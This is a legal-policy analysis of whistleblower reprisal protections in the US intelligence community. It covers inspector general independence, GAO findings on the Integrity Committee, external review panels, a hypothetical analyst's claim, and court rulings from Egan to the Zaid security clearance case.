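The arrangement still fits poorly with section 3033, which says that the ICIG "shall select, appoint, and employ" the office's staff. The section makes this subject to the DNI's policies, so a DNI could claim some say over hiring rules, but choosing a particular person to work there goes beyond setting rules. An employee deciding whether to report the DNI would want to know whether the DNI's adviser could see the complaint, and the statute's confidentiality rule would give limited reassurance if the adviser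 counts as part of the office.

Offices other than the ICIG's were also affected. The Congressional Research Service cites reporting from June 2026 that some inspectors general's offices had political appointees in management positions, which it calls a marked departure from past practice. The administration has also brought inspectors general into a government-wide anti-fraud task force created in March 2026. This could help agencies prevent fraud, but it could also leave inspectors general auditing procedures they helped design.

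### Hegseth's changes to complaints

On September 30, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officers at Quantico, Virginia, that he was overhauling the department's inspector general process, which he said had been "weaponized". He promised an end to frivolous complaints, anonymous complaints and repeat complainants, and to the long waits and legal limbo that sidetrack careers.

The complaint about delay is serious. An officer under investigation may miss a promotion or a command, and clearing the officer's name two years later does not bring the opportunity back. Faster screening would help that officer and also a complainant with good evidence, who has to keep working for the accused commander in the meantime.

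The promise about anonymous complaints carries more risk. Anonymous complainants withhold their names even from the inspector general, while confidential complainants give their names, which the inspector general must normally keep secret. Confidentiality may be enough to protect a clerk on a large base. But if only nine people know about a special access program, the commander may be able to guess who complained once investigators start asking questions. Ending anonymous complaints would therefore do the most harm to people in the most secret programs.

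Anonymity has never been much use for some complaints. An inspector general cannot investigate whether an employee suffered reprisal without knowing who the employee is, and cannot notify an unidentified complainant about an urgent concern. Losing anonymity would most affect people who want to report a problem and then stay out of it.

"Frivolous" also needs a definition. A complaint that a satellite program is wasting money may look frivolous to someone who has not seen the contract. If an inspector general has only a few days to screen the complaint, the complainant has to supply good evidence at the start, which is difficult when the evidence is classified and someone else holds it.

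Hegseth could not change the statutes by announcing a policy. Section 1034 of title 10 still protects a service member's lawful communication with an inspector general, and the urgent-concern deadlines still apply. The secretary may not stop the department's inspector general from investigating, except on the sensitive subjects listed in section 408. He has more influence over the inspectors general of the Army, Navy and Air Force, whose history and powers differ from those of the seven compared above.

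Newhouse (2025) reported in *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence* that good-government groups and lawmakers from both parties expected the administration's moves to discourage whistleblowers. They made this prediction within days of the speech, before anyone could measure its effect.

### The funding hold and GAO's findings

In September 2025 the White House budget office, directed by Russell Vought, withheld funds from the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency. The council trains investigators, recommends candidates for inspector general vacancies and runs Oversight.gov, a public website that collects inspectors general's reports. The budget office defended the decision by accusing inspectors general of partisanship and corruption.

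The hold effectively closed the council for more than a month, until the budget office released money in November. Oversight.gov went offline, along with the websites the council hosted for several inspectors general, including forms for reporting waste and fraud. The hold did not close the secure channels for classified details, which nobody should put into a public web form, but it made it harder for first-time complainants to find out whom to call.

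The council's Integrity Committee also handles noncriminal complaints against inspectors general and their senior staff. A whistleblower who thinks an inspector general suppressed a complaint for improper reasons could turn to it. GAO's *Inspectors General Integrity Committee* (2026), released in June, examined the committee's work from October 2020 to March 2025 and found serious weaknesses.

- The committee received 16,245 complaints, opened 460 cases and completed 15 investigations.
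- A single program manager decided which complaints were frivolous. The committee's policy required a lawyer to check those decisions, but that had stopped in January 2021.
- GAO estimated that only 24 percent of cases met all the time limits for opening and review.
- GAO looked closely at five completed investigations. The law sets a 150-day time frame, but the five took between 427 and 1,246 days.
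- The committee's final reports did not always match the conclusions of the office that had done the investigating, and did not fully explain the differences.

The council agreed with GAO's eight recommendations. The review period fell almost entirely before the 2025 removals and entirely before the funding hold, so neither can explain most of these failures.

House Republicans treated the findings as grounds for larger changes. In a July letter, the House Oversight Committee (2026) called the failures "systemic" and said it would consider taking investigations of inspector general offices away from the council. A House Republican bill would abolish the council. Former leaders of the council proposed reforming it instead (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspectors general are facing an identity crisis*). Moving these investigations to another body might speed them up, but if the President controlled that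 body, the administration would have another way to pressure inspectors general.

### The evidence for each side

The administration's best evidence comes from GAO's report. The slowest investigation took almost three and a half years, a long time to keep anyone's career in doubt. The 15,785 complaints that never became cases also suggest that a complaint office receives many complaints it cannot use.

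But those figures cover complaints about inspector general offices, not military commanders, and the five investigations were not a random sample. GAO worried that one person was already discarding complaints as weak without a second check, so some with merit might have gone uninvestigated. It did not recommend discarding weak complaints faster.

Critics of the administration point mainly to falling output. *Oversight diminished*, a July 2026 analysis by the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit that studies the federal workforce, found that some inspectors general issued far fewer reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than they had historically. Their staffs had also shrunk. The group saw little reason to think the offices were writing more ambitious reports instead. Katz and Alms (2026) also describe canceled reports and deleted web pages in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*.

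This is good evidence that parts of the government are getting less oversight. It is weaker evidence that whistleblowers are being deterred, because an office that loses a third of its auditors will publish less even if employees complain as often as before. It also reveals little about the intelligence agencies. The law does not require the ICIG or the CIA's inspector general to publish their semiannual reports or individual audits, so outsiders cannot reliably count how many they produce.

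Complaint numbers from before and after September 2025 would be more useful, but a drop could support either side. Hegseth could say people had stopped filing frivolous complaints, and his critics could say people with real ones were afraid to file. To tell which was true, an outside reviewer would have to read a sample of the complaints that inspectors general rejected at first screening and check whether the share with solid evidence had changed.

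## What counts as reprisal and who decides

Reprisal occurs when an official takes or threatens a harmful personnel or clearance action, or withholds a favorable one, because of a protected disclosure. A demotion two weeks after a report to an inspector general may be reprisal, but cold treatment from colleagues usually isn't. An inspector general investigates the claim, and the head of the agency then decides what to do. Even a panel of three inspectors general can only recommend action to the agency head.

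### The listed actions

Section 3234 of the U.S. Code lists the personnel actions that can be reprisal against an intelligence employee or a contractor's employee:

- appointments, promotions, reinstatements and restorations
- details, transfers and reassignments
- demotions, suspensions, terminations and other disciplinary or corrective actions
- performance evaluations
- decisions about pay, benefits or awards
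- decisions about education or training that could reasonably lead to an appointment, a promotion or an evaluation
- any other significant change in duties, responsibilities or working conditions

It is illegal for a supervisor to withhold a promotion or order a demotion because of a report. Threatening to do so is also illegal, even if the supervisor never carries out the threat. But the ban applies only to people with authority to take, direct, recommend or approve the action. The definition also leaves out employees whose positions are exempt from competitive hiring because of their confidential or policymaking character, so a senior policy adviser who is demoted may have no claim under section 3234.

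PPD-19 has a similar list but, according to ODNI's *What Are My IC Protections?*, adds a decision to order psychiatric testing or examination. An employee whose manager sends her to a psychiatrist after she reports fraud can rely on the directive, because the ICIG still accepts claims under it.

Section 3341(j) of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* bans reprisal through security clearances. The ban covers any retaliatory action on a person's clearance or "access determination", including a threat or a failure to act, such as leaving a renewal unprocessed. An access determination addresses both whether someone is eligible to see classified information and whether they have a need to know it.

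Under a 2014 provision, neither ban applies to an action against an employee if the agency dismisses the employee at the same time under one of several special powers and tells the intelligence committees within 30 days. The CIA director, for example, can dismiss an officer after determining that this is in the interest of the United States. If the director used that power against an officer who had reported a crime, and notified the committees in time, the officer would have no claim under either ban. The committees could ask why the officer was dismissed, but the agency does not have to show in its notice that the dismissal was unrelated to the report.

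### Harms the lists may miss

Isolation is hard to fit into the list of personnel actions. An analyst whose branch chief stops giving her work and leaves her out of every meeting can claim a significant change in her duties, but if her colleagues merely stop speaking to her, nobody has taken a personnel action.

Military law goes further. DeVine notes that section 1034 of title 10 also prohibits superiors from failing to respond when they know that subordinates are retaliating against or harassing a service member. A captain who knows that a platoon is harassing a sergeant for writing to Congress can therefore break the law by failing to respond. A civilian at the NSA would have to show that similar harassment had significantly changed her working conditions.

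An employee can also lose access to one secret program while keeping her clearance. Section 3341(j) should cover this loss, because the definition of an access determination includes need-to-know. The agency could reply that need-to-know depends on a person's assignments and that hers had changed. Challenging the new assignments as a personnel action too would help her, because the agency would then have to meet a higher standard of proof.

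Section 3234 does not list investigations as personnel actions. If a manager orders an audit of an analyst's timecards after she reports him, the audit is probably not a personnel action in itself, though a resulting reprimand would be. She has a stronger claim if the security office opens an inquiry into her clearance, because section 3341(j) covers "any action" on it. Service members don't have to argue that an investigation counts as reprisal, because section 1034 expressly prohibits retaliatory investigations.

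Since December 2024, Congress has required the head of an intelligence agency to notify the intelligence committees within 10 days when the agency refers an allegation of misconduct by a civilian employee to the Justice Department. This is a limited safeguard. It doesn't make the referral count as reprisal, but the committees can check whether the referral came soon after a complaint.

### One employee's claim

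Ellen is a hypothetical analyst at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA). In January she tells the agency's inspector general that her branch has paid a company for satellite images it never delivered. In March her branch chief gives her a poor evaluation and moves her to a records job. The security office suspends her clearance the same week, citing a foreign trip she reported late, and revokes it in September. Ellen now has a claim about her job and another about her clearance.

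| Step | Who decides | What they can order | What they can only recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprisal complaint | Inspector general | No remedy | Corrective action by the agency |
| Agency decision | NGA's director, or a designee in a clearance appeal | A return to her old job, back pay, a restored clearance | Nothing; this is the decision |
| Further appeal, clearance claim only | DNI | An "order", whose contents the statute does not specify | Not specified |
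| Request for an external review panel | ICIG | Whether to convene a panel | No remedy at this stage |
| Panel review | Three inspectors general, by majority | No remedy | A return to her old job, reconsideration of her clearance |
| Response to the panel | NGA's director | The same remedies as before | Nothing; this is the decision |

Each intelligence agency runs its own review process under PPD-19 and Intelligence Community Directive 120, which applies PPD-19 across the community. ODNI amended the directive in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection* (2016), partly to add requirements for appeals over access to classified information.

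Ellen should start with an inspector general. She may prefer the Defense Department's to the NGA's, because the NGA's director appoints its inspector general. The quality of the investigation could depend on the office. GAO (2020) reviewed six intelligence inspectors general and made 23 recommendations, including some on planning investigations and checking their quality.

If the inspector general finds that the branch chief retaliated, PPD-19 requires NGA's director to "carefully consider" the findings and recommendations. The director does not have to accept them and could leave Ellen in the records job. Section 3234 sets no deadline for the investigation. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) lists six reprisal investigations that the office completed between October 2025 and March 2026. Four have case numbers beginning with 23, which suggests they took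 about two years or more.

Ellen cannot appeal the March suspension of her clearance if the agency imposed it to conduct an investigation and it lasts no more than a year. The agency head can extend that period by certifying that a longer suspension is necessary to prevent imminent harm to national security. Ellen can still report the suspension to an inspector general as reprisal, but she may spend months away from classified work before she can appeal.

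After the September revocation, Ellen has 90 days to appeal within the NGA. An inspector general then has 180 days to gather evidence and report to the director or a designee, unless Ellen and the agency agree to an extension or the inspector general decides in writing that the work needs more time. Ellen should have a chance to present witnesses where possible. The agency's procedures must let her keep her government employment during the appeal "to the extent practicable", though the statute doesn't mention pay.

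If the agency rules against a whistleblower, she has 60 days to appeal to the DNI. The DNI must notify the intelligence committees when issuing an order in such an appeal.

### The external review panel

Ellen can also ask the ICIG for an external review panel once the NGA has made its final decision. She doesn't have to appeal to the DNI first. PPD-19 created the panels, and Congress put them into section 3236 of the U.S. Code in December 2019.

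Under the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *External Review Panel Procedures* (2020), Ellen has 60 days to request a panel and must identify specific mistakes in the earlier review. She is not entitled to a panel. The ICIG first gathers the record, giving the agency's inspector general 30 days to hand over documents. Once the record is complete, the ICIG has 90 days to look for a factual or legal mistake, new evidence or basic unfairness. A mistake or new evidence must be important enough to change the result.

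The ICIG normally chairs the panel, and a computer picks two other inspectors general at random from a list of 11 departments and agencies. No inspector general can review a decision by their own agency. The ICIG made the rule requiring a random draw, although section 3236 would let the ICIG choose the members.

The panel can decide from the existing file or take new evidence. It normally upholds a factual finding supported by "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable person might accept even if others would disagree. Unless the panel finds a legal mistake, important new evidence or basic unfairness, Ellen could therefore lose even if its members would have found reprisal themselves.

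Section 3236 gives a panel 270 days to finish, compared with 180 under PPD-19. NGA's director then has 90 days to give any recommendations "full consideration" and report what the agency has done. If the director doesn't report, the DNI must tell the President, but reporting that the agency will do nothing meets the requirement.

A panel would help Ellen most if the inspector general had wrongly found no reprisal. If the inspector general had found reprisal and the director had refused to act, the panel could only send another recommendation to the same director. Even if Ellen files immediately and everyone meets their deadlines, the process can take about 16 months, or longer if the ICIG asks for more documents.

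People outside the intelligence community can also use these panels for clearance claims. At OPM, the federal personnel agency, the director makes a final decision after considering the inspector general's recommendations, and the employee can then request a panel.

### Proving reprisal

Ellen's disclosure must have been a contributing factor in the action against her, but it does not have to be the main reason. In civil-service cases, employees often establish this by showing that an official knew about the disclosure and acted soon afterward. The same evidence should help Ellen, since enforcement is meant to follow civil-service practice. Her branch chief moved her two months after her disclosure, so the main question is whether he knew about it.

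The agency can still win by proving that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure. For a personnel action, the panel's procedures require "clear and convincing" evidence of this, which is also the standard in ordinary civil-service cases. For a clearance action, the agency needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning its account is more likely true than not. DeVine says the lower standard applies to both, but the provision he cites covers only clearances.

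Suppose the evidence shows a 60 percent chance that the NGA would have taken both actions anyway. The agency would win on the clearance because 60 percent is more likely than not, but lose on the records job because 60 percent falls well short of clear and convincing evidence.

Section 3341(j) also requires the reviewer to give "utmost deference" to the agency's assessment of the particular threat to national security. If the NGA considers late reports of foreign travel dangerous, the reviewer is unlikely to disagree. But Ellen can dispute whether the agency would have acted on that danger. If five colleagues reported trips just as late and kept their clearances, she has good evidence that it would not have.

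These rules make revoking a clearance a more effective means of reprisal than a demotion. Revocation can end an employee's career, but the agency needs less evidence to defend it, and courts will not review its merits.

### Remedies

If Ellen wins her job claim, the remedy should put her as close as possible to where she would have been without the reprisal. According to the Congressional Research Service, PPD-19 allows reinstatement, back pay and attorney's fees. Section 3234 doesn't list remedies or cap damages.

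Section 3341(j) is more specific about clearances. Ellen could receive back pay and related benefits, travel expenses and up to $300,000 in compensatory damages. The agency "shall" take corrective action once the appeal establishes a violation, a stronger duty than careful consideration. But the agency decides the appeal, so this duty applies only if the agency rules against itself. An external panel can recommend that the agency reconsider her eligibility for access, but it cannot restore her clearance.

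Ellen has no right to sue under these sections. Section 3341 does not authorize court review of the agency's action or a private lawsuit over the merits of a clearance decision.

### Contractors and service members

A contractor works for a company, but the agency controls her access to classified information. If the agency takes away that access and the company has no unclassified work for her, she may lose her job without anyone at the agency firing her.

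Section 3234 bans reprisals by officials at both the agency and the company. The company generally cannot excuse a reprisal on the grounds that an agency official requested it, unless the request was an order that left the company no choice and that the official had authority to give. Even then, the ban still applies to the official, so the company's employee could bring a claim over that official's conduct.

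The Intelligence Community Inspector General (ICIG) investigated a complaint of this kind from a contractor at the DNI's office. The contractor alleged that two of the office's employees had revoked access to its computer systems, recommended that the main contractor end the complainant's contract, and blocked a polygraph because of protected disclosures. The ICIG did not substantiate the complaint, but the investigation shows that a claim about losing system access can be investigated, at least when the complaint also alleges more serious harms.

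A contractor who wins a reprisal claim may still not get her job back. Section 3341(j) treats the contracting agency as her employer for a clearance claim, so the agency can restore her access to classified information. But neither that section nor section 3234 expressly lets the agency order the company to rehire her, which an agency head can do on ordinary Defense contracts.

Directive 120 protects contractors and service members against clearance reprisals but not personnel reprisals. A sergeant at the NSA who loses both her assignment and her clearance would therefore use section 1034 for the assignment and the directive for the clearance. The military process has some advantages for her. DeVine notes that the inspector general must give her periodic updates, and that the Defense Department can ease her hardship after a preliminary finding instead of waiting for the final one.

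### Protecting a whistleblower's identity

An inspector general must normally keep a complainant's name confidential, but DeVine notes that the ICIG may give it to a Justice Department official deciding whether to prosecute. The ICIG can withhold it from people who request records under the Freedom of Information Act. The Privacy Act generally prevents agencies from releasing a person's records without written consent, with an exception for disclosures to Congress.

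These rules don't help much if a supervisor works out who complained. Section 3234 does not list revealing a whistleblower's name as a personnel action. If Ellen's branch chief guessed that she was the source and told the whole office, Ellen would have to show that being named significantly changed her working conditions.

Confidentiality can also make reprisal harder to prove. The branch chief may say he didn't know Ellen had complained, and his claim would be more believable because the inspector general kept her name secret. She would need evidence that he suspected her, for example that only three people had seen the invoices. If she had reported the missing images to him directly, she would have given up her anonymity but could easily prove that he knew.

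Ellen cannot request an external panel anonymously. She must give her full name and agency, and the ICIG tells the agency's head whether a panel will review the case.

### What the panels have decided

In May 2016, the first panel found that the NSA's inspector general, George Ellard, had retaliated against an NSA employee, according to *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation*, an investigation by the Project On Government Oversight, a private watchdog group. Ellard had argued in 2014 that Edward Snowden could safely have brought his concerns to him.

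The Defense Department's inspector general had already investigated the claim and could not substantiate it. The panel, the inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Treasury and the CIA, interviewed witnesses itself and reached the opposite conclusion. The ICIG at the time, Charles McCullough, stepped aside because he had once worked for Ellard. Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016) reported that the NSA's director placed Ellard on leave and proposed to dismiss him.

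Ellard kept a job at the NSA. His lawyer said the office of an assistant secretary of defense had reviewed the panel's finding and rejected it, according to the Libertarian Institute's *The Curious Case Of Ex-NSA Inspector General George Ellard* (2017), an opinion article critical of the outcome. Ellard was accused of refusing to choose the employee for a vacancy in his office. The lawyer said the review found Ellard had played no role in that decision and called the evidence of his motive "circumstantial and speculative".

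The Pentagon confirmed only that Ellard was still an NSA employee after "thorough adjudication procedures". According to the article, neither the panel's findings nor the later review was public, so outsiders could not judge which was right. The Project On Government Oversight could not find out what remedy, if any, the employee received.

Employees had requested panels about 18 times by December 2016. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *IC IG Semiannual Report* (2025) and the 2026 report give more recent figures.

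| | October 2024 to March 2025 | October 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | 10 | 5 |
| Requests closed | 3 | 3 |
| Requests under assessment | 27 | 28 |
| Panel activity | No decisions | One panel awaiting notice of its members |

The ICIG also returned one case to an agency's inspector general in the earlier period. Another case went to an outside inspector general because the ICIG had conducted the investigation the employee was challenging.

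The reports do not explain why the ICIG closed the six requests, so it is unclear how many employees got what they wanted. The backlog is serious, because at three closures every six months the ICIG would need more than four and a half years to clear 28 requests, even if nobody filed another. The 90-day limit on assessments doesn't prevent such delays, because it starts only when the ICIG has a complete record.

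## Why courts will not review a clearance decision

An employee who loses a security clearance after reporting wrongdoing usually cannot ask a court to decide whether the report was the real reason. Courts may check whether the agency followed its procedures, but they refuse to judge whether an employee deserved to keep a clearance. The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), which did not involve whistleblowing.

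### Thomas Egan's job at the submarine base

In November 1981 Thomas Egan started work at a base in Bremerton, Washington, where the Navy repaired and resupplied its Trident submarines. The submarines carried nuclear weapons, so the Navy classed every job on the base as sensitive, including Egan's job as a laborer. The Navy gave him limited duties and did not let him board a submarine while it investigated his background.

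In February 1983 the Navy told Egan that it intended to deny him a clearance. It cited convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had left off his job application, and his own statements about past drinking problems. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, that he had not understood the form to ask about convictions more than seven years old, and that alcohol had not been a problem for three years. He also sent favorable material from supervisors. The Navy denied the clearance and removed him that July, because the base had no job he could do without one.

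The Navy could have removed Egan under either of two procedures. Under the ordinary one, an agency must show cause for a removal, and the employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board. Under a national security provision, section 7532 of title 5, the head of an agency can suspend an employee immediately and remove him after a hearing inside the agency, with no appeal to the Board. The Navy used the ordinary procedure, so Egan appealed.

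The Board's hearing official ruled for Egan because the Navy had not listed its criteria or shown that it had weighed his conduct against the interests of national security. The full Board reversed her, holding that it had no authority to review the merits of a clearance denial. The Federal Circuit disagreed, but the Supreme Court sided with the Board by five votes to three.

Justice Harry Blackmun's majority opinion allowed the Board to decide whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had denied one, whether Egan had received the procedures the law required, and whether the Navy could feasibly have transferred him to a nonsensitive job. The Board could not review whether the Navy had a good reason for the denial.

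Justice Byron White, writing for the three dissenters, argued that Congress had guaranteed every dismissed employee a hearing on the reasons, either before the Board under the ordinary procedure or inside the agency under section 7532. In his view, the majority had let the Navy avoid both. He warned that an employee could now lose his job over a false allegation without any right to a hearing on whether it was true. He argued that an agency that did not trust the Board with a sensitive case could use section 7532.

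The majority answered that section 7532 was harsher on employees, since the agency could stop their pay at once. It added that Egan had received notice, access to the evidence, a chance to respond and an internal appeal. This overstates the value of that appeal to him, because the Navy removed him before its appeals board had ruled.

### The Court's reasoning

The majority gave four main reasons for barring the Board from reviewing clearance decisions. These reasons are more persuasive in a case like Egan's, where nobody questioned the Navy's motives, than in a case of alleged reprisal.

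The Court began by describing a clearance decision as a prediction of whether a person might compromise secrets, perhaps under pressure. An official can refuse a clearance for reasons that involve no misconduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. The general standard allows a clearance only when it is "clearly consistent with the interests of the national security", so doubtful cases should go against the applicant. The Board asks only whether an agency's case is more likely right than wrong, and the majority thought that reviewing clearances this way would favor granting them.

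But a reprisal claim concerns a past act. Courts regularly decide whether an employer acted out of revenge, and a judge could find that a security officer revoked a clearance because of a complaint without deciding whether the complainant can be trusted with secrets. The government's best answer is that the two questions are hard to separate. An agency accused of reprisal will nearly always point to a security concern, such as an unreported foreign contact, and the judge must then decide whether that concern alone would have led to the revocation.

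The Court also thought it "obvious that no one has a 'right' to a security clearance". That is true, but a person with no right to a benefit may still have a right not to lose it for a forbidden reason. Section 3234, for example, forbids an intelligence agency to withhold a promotion because of a protected disclosure, though no one has a right to a promotion. White cited *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), in which a contractor's employee had lost his clearance. The Court said there that it would not assume the President or Congress meant to let people lose their professions without a full hearing unless one of them had said so explicitly.

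The third reason was the President's constitutional role as commander in chief. The majority wrote that his authority to control access to national security information "exists quite apart from any explicit congressional grant". Congress may still be able to limit that authority. It has its own constitutional powers over the armed forces and federal spending, and it already legislates on who may hold a clearance. For example, it generally bars agencies from granting one to a person who uses illegal drugs. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed in a current case about clearances, cites this legislation to argue that the President's power is not exclusive.

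Finally, the majority said that it was not "reasonably possible for an outside nonexpert body" to review a prediction about security. White replied that courts had already decided clearance cases without any documented harm to national security. The Board routinely judged employees' loyalty and trustworthiness, and it could examine classified documents in private. Egan's case, which concerned criminal records and a job application, did not seem to involve any classified documents. The argument from expertise also assumes that an expert made the decision, which is not always true.

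### Whether Congress could change the rule

After giving these reasons, the Court wrote that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". Lawyers still disagree about how much the Court conceded with that qualification.

On one reading, *Egan* interprets a statute. The Court described the question as a narrow one about the Board's authority "by statute". In the last part of the opinion, the Court examines the civil service law and its history, and notes that the Board's predecessor had apparently never reviewed a clearance decision. If this reading is right, Congress could let the Board or a court hear clearance cases by passing a law that clearly says so.

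Fisher (2009) defends this reading in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress. He argues that the case was originally about what Congress intended, and that the Court strayed from that question when it discussed the President's constitutional powers. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2009), he examined more than 180 later court decisions and concluded that people had often misunderstood the case.

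On the other reading, *Egan* recognizes a constitutional limit, and a law that let judges restore clearances would be invalid. The Trump administration took a similar position in February 2026. It told an appeals court that the Constitution leaves decisions about access to sensitive national security material to the executive branch, and that judges may not second-guess them (Washington Examiner, *Judge overstepped by ordering Mark Zaid's security clearance restored*, 2026).

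The government's arguments in 1987 supported both readings. According to the Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, the government's lawyer told the justices that the Constitution did not "require or authorize" the Board to decide the merits of a clearance. He then said that the most plausible reading of the statute was the Board's own, that it could review procedures but not substance.

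The opinion's wording favors the statutory reading, because the Court made an exception for cases in which Congress had provided for review. That exception would be odd if the Constitution prevented Congress from doing so. Defenders of the constitutional reading have to treat the exception as a description of what courts had traditionally done rather than a statement about what Congress may do.

Congress has not provided for court review of clearance reprisals, so the outcome for a whistleblower is currently the same under either reading. The disagreement would matter if Congress provided for such review.

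### General laws and jobs without secrets

The State Department suspended the security clearance of an employee named Hesse, then suspended him from his job. He claimed that both suspensions were reprisals for whistleblowing and argued that Congress had already authorized review of such clearance decisions. In 1994, Congress had extended the civil-service whistleblower law to cover any significant change in duties or working conditions, which Hesse thought included losing a clearance. In *Hesse v. Department of State* (2000), the Federal Circuit held that this general wording was not specific enough, so the Merit Systems Protection Board could not consider whether a clearance decision was a reprisal.

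The same court later extended *Egan* to employees who never see classified information. *Kaplan v. Conyers* (2013) involved an accounting technician and an employee of the agency that runs military grocery stores. The Defense Department had found them unfit for "sensitive" positions, a label it gives to some jobs that involve no secrets. A majority of the full court held that the Board could not review the merits of those findings, because *Egan* protected national security judgments in general and a person in a sensitive position can do harm without access to classified documents.

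The three dissenters in *Conyers* objected that the majority had extended the rule beyond its original justification, the President's authority over classified information. Their objection is strong in the case of whistleblowers outside the intelligence agencies, because an agency decides which of its jobs are sensitive and so has some control over which dismissals the Board can fully review.

Courts are still refining what kind of limit *Egan* imposes. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled against a former Department of Homeland Security employee who alleged that his clearance had stalled in retaliation for earlier complaints of disability discrimination. The court called *Egan* a "nonjurisdictional limit", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former DHS Worker's Appeal of Security Clearance Review Denied* (2026). The government can usually waive such a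 limit, whereas a court normally has to enforce a jurisdictional one even if neither side raises it.

### Constitutional claims

In June 1988, four months after *Egan*, the Supreme Court decided a case that looked more promising for intelligence employees. The CIA had dismissed an electronics technician, known in court as John Doe, after he told a security officer that he was gay. The director had used his statutory power to dismiss any employee whenever he considered it advisable in the interests of the United States.

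The Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that this statute was too broad for a judge to decide whether the director had applied it properly. But Doe could still claim that the dismissal violated the Constitution. The Court said that Congress had to make its intention clear if it wanted to bar courts from hearing constitutional claims.

For the next 36 years, it was unclear whether an employee could use *Webster* to bring a constitutional claim about a clearance. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that hears many national security cases, rejected such claims in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024). Lee was an FBI intelligence officer. FEDweek, a publication for federal employees, reports that a polygraph ended when he refused to answer more questions about information he had shared with the media. The FBI revoked his clearance and then fired him because his job required one.

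Lee alleged discrimination based on race and national origin, and retaliation for protected speech. The court unanimously held that it could not hear any of his claims. Yale Journal on Regulation's *D.C. Circuit Review*, a commentary on the court's decisions, explains that the judges distinguished *Webster* because that case concerned an agency head's statutory power to fire people, not a clearance decision.

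If the CIA director fires an officer for criticizing the agency, she can bring a First Amendment claim under *Webster*. But if the agency revokes her clearance for the same criticism and she then loses her job, *Lee* prevents the D.C. courts from reviewing the basis for the revocation. The court in *Lee* explained that judges have no workable standard for second-guessing a prediction about security, whichever law the employee invokes.

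The court also wrote that Congress had "attempted neither to restrict, nor to make judicially reviewable" the executive's clearance decisions, in a passage quoted by *Executive Overreach and the Rule of Law in Trump II*, a Stanford Law Review symposium. The court was correct about judicial review, but its statement about restrictions is hard to reconcile with the ban on clearance reprisals in section 3341(j). Lee had sued under the Constitution and an anti-discrimination law, so the court did not have to decide what that ban means. A future whistleblower could use the ban to argue that Congress has now supplied a standard, but the same section states that it does not authorize court review.

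### False reports and unlawful methods

The D.C. Circuit has allowed two narrower kinds of claim. The first is against colleagues who knowingly give the security office false information. In *Rattigan v. Holder* (2012), FBI agent Wilfred Rattigan, who had complained of discrimination, alleged that officials retaliated by reporting him to the Bureau's Security Division as a possible risk. The court held that *Egan* bars review of decisions by the division's trained staff, but not of other employees' decisions to pass on accusations they knew were false.

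Proving what a colleague knew is difficult, and in 2015 the same court ruled for the FBI because Rattigan lacked sufficient evidence that anyone had knowingly lied. The exception also does not cover an employee whose accuser tells the truth for a bad reason. Suppose an analyst reports her manager for fraud, and he takes revenge by searching her travel records and reporting a trip she forgot to disclose. She might have a claim under *Rattigan*'s reasoning if he had invented the trip, but his motive alone does not bring her within the exception.

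*Rattigan* was also a suit under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. The intelligence whistleblower laws give employees no right to sue, so even an analyst with proof of a lie would need another law that allows a suit.

The second kind of claim challenges an agency's methods. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Greenberg* (1993), employees objected that a clearance questionnaire violated their privacy and their right not to incriminate themselves. The D.C. Circuit agreed to hear their claims because the employees were not asking it to decide who deserved a clearance. The court explained that even an agency with complete discretion over that decision has no right to gather evidence by searching employees' homes without a warrant.

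### Mark Zaid's suit

The most important current test of this distinction involves Mark Zaid, a whistleblowers' lawyer who represented the employee who filed the Ukraine complaint and is one of the lawyers in the Gabbard complaint. He had held clearances for more than two decades when Gabbard announced on social media in March 2025 that she had revoked his. Trump then signed a memorandum stating that access to classified information for Zaid and 14 others was "no longer in the national interest". The agencies carried it out without giving Zaid notice of any charges, a chance to respond or an individual review.

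Zaid sued in May 2025. That December, Judge Amir Ali of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President* (2025) that he could hear the case. Ali accepted that *Egan* and *Lee* would prevent him from reviewing an agency's judgment that Zaid was a security risk, but no agency had made one. The memorandum did not mention national security, and the government conceded that the agencies had not followed their normal process. Zaid was challenging the lack of any process, which Ali considered a question about methods, as in *Greenberg*.

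Ali found that Zaid was likely to win on three grounds. First, on the evidence so far, the "sole reason" for the revocation was his work for whistleblowers and other clients opposed to the government, which would violate the First Amendment. Second, the government had denied him due process when it damaged his reputation and his ability to practice his profession. He had no property right in a clearance, but public accusations combined with lost work affected a liberty that the Constitution protects. Third, the revocation had interfered with his clients' right to choose their lawyer.

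The harm to Zaid's clients is the most relevant to other whistleblowers. After the revocation, the government refused to let Zaid see a complaint he had helped a client file. He could not attend the classified part of another client's interview with a congressional committee, though the client had asked for him. He also had to disregard classified information he had already learned in pending cases. A whistleblower with compartmented evidence may find very few lawyers with the experience and access to help. An administration that can revoke any of their clearances without a reason can weaken many complaints at once.

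Ali ordered the government to stop giving effect to the revocation, starting on January 13, 2026. His order applies only to Zaid and only to action under the memorandum. The agencies may still suspend or revoke his clearance for independent reasons if they use their ordinary process. In January, Law360's *Zaid v. Executive Office of the President et al* reported that the government would obey the order while it appealed, but had not ruled out another attempt by intelligence agencies on new grounds. Law & Crime, a legal news site, later reported that Zaid had his clearance back.

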